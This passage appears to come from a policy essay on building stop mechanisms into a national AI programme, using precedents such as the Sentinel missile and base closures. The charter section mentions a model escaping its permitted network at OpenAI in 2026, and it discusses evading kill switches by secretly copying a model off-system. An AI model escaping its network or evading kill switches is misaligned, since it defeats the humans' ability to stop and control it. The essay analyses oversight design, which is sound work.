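The Sentinel intercontinental missile, unrelated to the missile defence of the same name, is a recent test of the trigger. Northrop Grumman is developing it to replace the Minuteman III missiles of the 1970s. When the Pentagon declared a critical breach in January 2024, Sentinel was on track to cost about $160 billion, more than twice the original estimate (Air Force Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*, 2026). In July William LaPlante, the official in charge of weapons buying, put the cost at $140.9 billion and certified that the missile was critical to national defence.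 He also withdrew its approval for full development and ordered a new plan (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM to Have First Launch in 2027*).

In October 2026 the Air Force announced that it would build new silos because converting the old ones had proved unachievable. It does not expect to finish the environmental study until spring 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*. New cost figures were still not ready in September (Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* (2026)).

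Work continued in the meantime. In August the Air Force began building a training centre in California for Sentinel's crews (Eurasia Review's *Sentinel ICBM Program Gains Momentum*). On 2 December Northrop said the Air Force had approved the start of flight tests in 2027, and that more than 10,000 people and 500 suppliers were working on the missile (Interfax's *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel*). The Air Force hoped to regain the development approval by the end of the year (the U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence*), but apparently did not.

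The trigger therefore exposed a bad plan and helped to change it, while the workforce stayed in place and construction began. Sentinel's constituency does not fully explain its survival, because the Pentagon also regards land-based missiles as one of the three parts of the nuclear deterrent, and the Minuteman cannot last for ever. But the law required the Secretary's department to judge whether its own missile was essential, and there was always little doubt that it would say yes.

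### Milestone reviews

A milestone review is a scheduled decision at which a programme must show certain results to get its next stage of funding. The Pentagon's three main reviews are Milestones A, B and C. Milestone B, the approval that Sentinel lost, lets a programme begin full engineering work.

Sentinel first passed Milestone B in September 2020. In 2026 GAO listed the deficiencies that had contributed to the later breach and that the Air Force still had to correct. The Air Force needed a single schedule for the whole project and more mature software development tools. One would expect a review to demand both before approving a project that must replace more than 600 facilities in five states.

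Other programmes have also passed review too soon. A 2017 study by the research organisation RAND found that the Air Force programmes whose costs grew most had typically been approved too early at Milestone B. In 2012 GAO reported that the Department of Homeland Security had formally reviewed 49 major programmes since 2008 and allowed 43 of them to proceed without verifying that they had the information its own policy required. Officials attributed this to a departmental culture that put carrying out missions quickly ahead of careful buying.

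A reviewer who thinks the country urgently needs the product will be reluctant to delay it because of a missing schedule. An AI programme set up to beat China would put its reviewers under the same pressure.

### Closing bases as a package

Congress has overcome strong local interests at least once, when it closed military bases. In 1977 it had required the Pentagon to give notice and study the environmental effects before closing a large base. The Pentagon closed hardly any over the next decade, because legislators could use the delay to defend bases in their own districts.

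In 1988 Congress tried a different way of closing military bases. An independent commission drew up a list, which Congress could reject only as a whole. In the later rounds of 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005, the Pentagon proposed a list, the commission revised it, and the president accepted or returned it as a whole. The closures then went ahead unless Congress voted them down within 45 days. It never did, and the five rounds closed more than 350 sites, large and small.

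The method worked because most members of Congress had no large base on any one list. A member whose district was losing a base could protest and vote no, but could not trade favours with colleagues to save that base alone. The closures also went ahead if Congress did nothing, just as a programme with a sunset clause ends unless it is renewed.

The commission could still be persuaded. In 2005 it spared Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota, home to many of the B-1 bombers, after the state's politicians fought hard for the base and the commission concluded that moving the aircraft would save no money. The Pentagon has repeatedly asked for another round since then, but Congress has refused to authorise one.

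Base closures are also an easier case than restraint on AI. Most people in Washington agreed that the country had too many bases after the Cold War, and the commission only had to decide which ones to close. A package vote could stop legislators from saving an AI programme site by site, but only after Congress had accepted that the programme might have to end.

### Two wartime bodies

Of the two large research organisations the United States ran during the Second World War, only the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) was designed to be temporary. President Roosevelt created it in 1941, and the engineer Vannevar Bush led it. It worked mainly through contracts with universities and companies, where scientists developed radar, a fuze that set off a shell near its target, and methods for producing penicillin. Bush began planning the OSRD's closure during the war, and it closed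 in December 1947.

The Manhattan Project began within the Office of Scientific Research and Development, but the Army took it over and built factories and towns for it at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Hanford in Washington State and Los Alamos in New Mexico. On 1 January 1947 the Army handed these over to the permanent Atomic Energy Commission.

OSRD was easier to close because many of its scientists were on leave from universities that wanted them back, and its contractors had other business. Hanford's reactors had been built to make plutonium for bombs and had no other obvious use. But the design of the two bodies does not fully explain why one lasted, because the government still wanted atomic bombs after 1945 and would probably have found someone to make them even if the Army had owned no factories.

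Bush had made OSRD easy to close, but the military still wanted much of its research and found other ways to continue it. The Johns Hopkins laboratory that developed the proximity fuze, for example, moved to a Navy contract and still works for the armed forces.

### A charter for an AI programme

A charter could borrow from all these devices. A later Congress could always repeal it, so the charter would work mainly by forcing supporters to justify the programme in public.

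Its first clause might end the programme after four years unless both chambers renewed it in a separate recorded vote. The clause should also say that training stops on that date even if contracts or other legal permissions are still running, which would avoid what happened with Section 702. Supporters could evade the clause by passing a series of short extensions, waiving the separate-vote rule, or moving the work to another agency under a new name. The programme would also lose some talented researchers, because those with secure offers from private companies may not want a job that could end in four years. OSRD attracted excellent people to temporary work, but that was during a world war.

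An expiry date might also make the programme less useful as a bargaining chip, the role Nixon said he had wanted for Safeguard. China would have less reason to offer concessions for a halt if it expected Congress to let the programme lapse anyway.

Forethought has proposed a different kind of time limit, for a project run by several democratic countries. Its draft treaty, in *An international project to develop AGI*, sets interim rules and requires permanent ones within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. *AGI and World Government* (2026), also from Forethought, argues that people will design better institutions once they have thought longer and have AGI to help them.

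The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Governments set it up under interim agreements in 1964, when the American member had 61 per cent of the votes. The permanent agreements of 1971 limited any member to 40 per cent, so a dominant country has given up power at a renegotiation before. But a satellite network did not enable the United States to defy its partners, whereas Forethought thinks the first AGI project could become powerful enough to act as a world government. If so, five years after AGI may be far too late to renegotiate. The time limit also applies only to how the project is governed, so the project itself would continue. The proposal's author says he has grown more hesitant about an international project since first writing it.

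The proposal would also give the project's data centres kill switches, which are more useful for stopping it. The leaders of every founding country could use them, but a member could evade them by secretly copying a model to computers outside the system. The author doubts that the United States would accept the switches and suggests that each country might instead control only its own share of the chips.

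None of the other clauses would work without outside evaluators. Congress could pay them from a separate budget, give them the necessary clearances and let them report to it directly. The programme could still obstruct them by delaying access, classifying their findings or hiring away the best of them. Sharing the programme's secrets with more people would also increase the risk of leaks. Few people are qualified to be evaluators, and many of them would have worked for the programme or might hope to.

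With such evaluators in place, the charter could require training to stop at once if a model can do, or has done, certain things. One trigger might be a finding that a model can carry out most of the programme's research without human help. Another might be a model's escape from its permitted network, which happened at OpenAI in 2026. The president could restart training only by sending Congress a signed explanation that expired after 90 days.

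A president could sign a new explanation every 90 days, much as the Pentagon has certified most of its troubled weapons. Managers could also avoid testing for a dangerous ability or quietly move the threshold. The Pentagon used to avoid breaches by revising its cost estimates, until Congress required it to compare costs with the original estimate too. An AI charter could let only the evaluators loosen a threshold. Triggers would cause some needless stops, during which a rival could catch up, and staff might hide small accidents if reporting them halted everyone's work.

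A limit on the number of sites would keep the programme from winning over legislators by placing jobs in their districts, as the B-1 did. The charter might allow three, all in cities large enough that losing the jobs would do little harm. Contractors could get round the limit by spreading subcontracts across other districts, and partner universities could add many more, as they have for the Genesis Mission. Having so few sites would also make the programme easier to attack or sabotage, and it would have fewer supporters in Congress when it needed money for good reasons. The limit also conflicts with Forethought's plan, which would put half the computing power outside the United States so that no single country could seize it all.

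Federal contracts usually let the government cancel and pay the contractor's costs, but the two sides may then argue for years about the bill. A contract could instead fix a cancellation fee in advance and reduce it each year, so that legislators could see what stopping would cost. A contractor might try to negotiate a fee so large that cancelling looked wasteful, so the programme's charter would need to cap the fee, and companies would charge more for accepting the cap. The government should also own the models, as the project does in Forethought's draft. Otherwise a company that lost its contract could go on training the same model for other customers.

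The last clause would guarantee staff other work if the programme ended. Most AI researchers would not need this guarantee, but it would matter more to technicians and security staff. It might also let insiders criticise the programme as freely as Bell Laboratories criticised Safeguard.

The programme could use the guarantee to keep its team together and ready to restart, much as stockpile stewardship has kept warhead designers employed. A rival that saw the same people in the same buildings might doubt that the work had stopped. The government could reassure the rival by dispersing the team and dismantling the computers, but it would then take longer to restart if the rival cheated.
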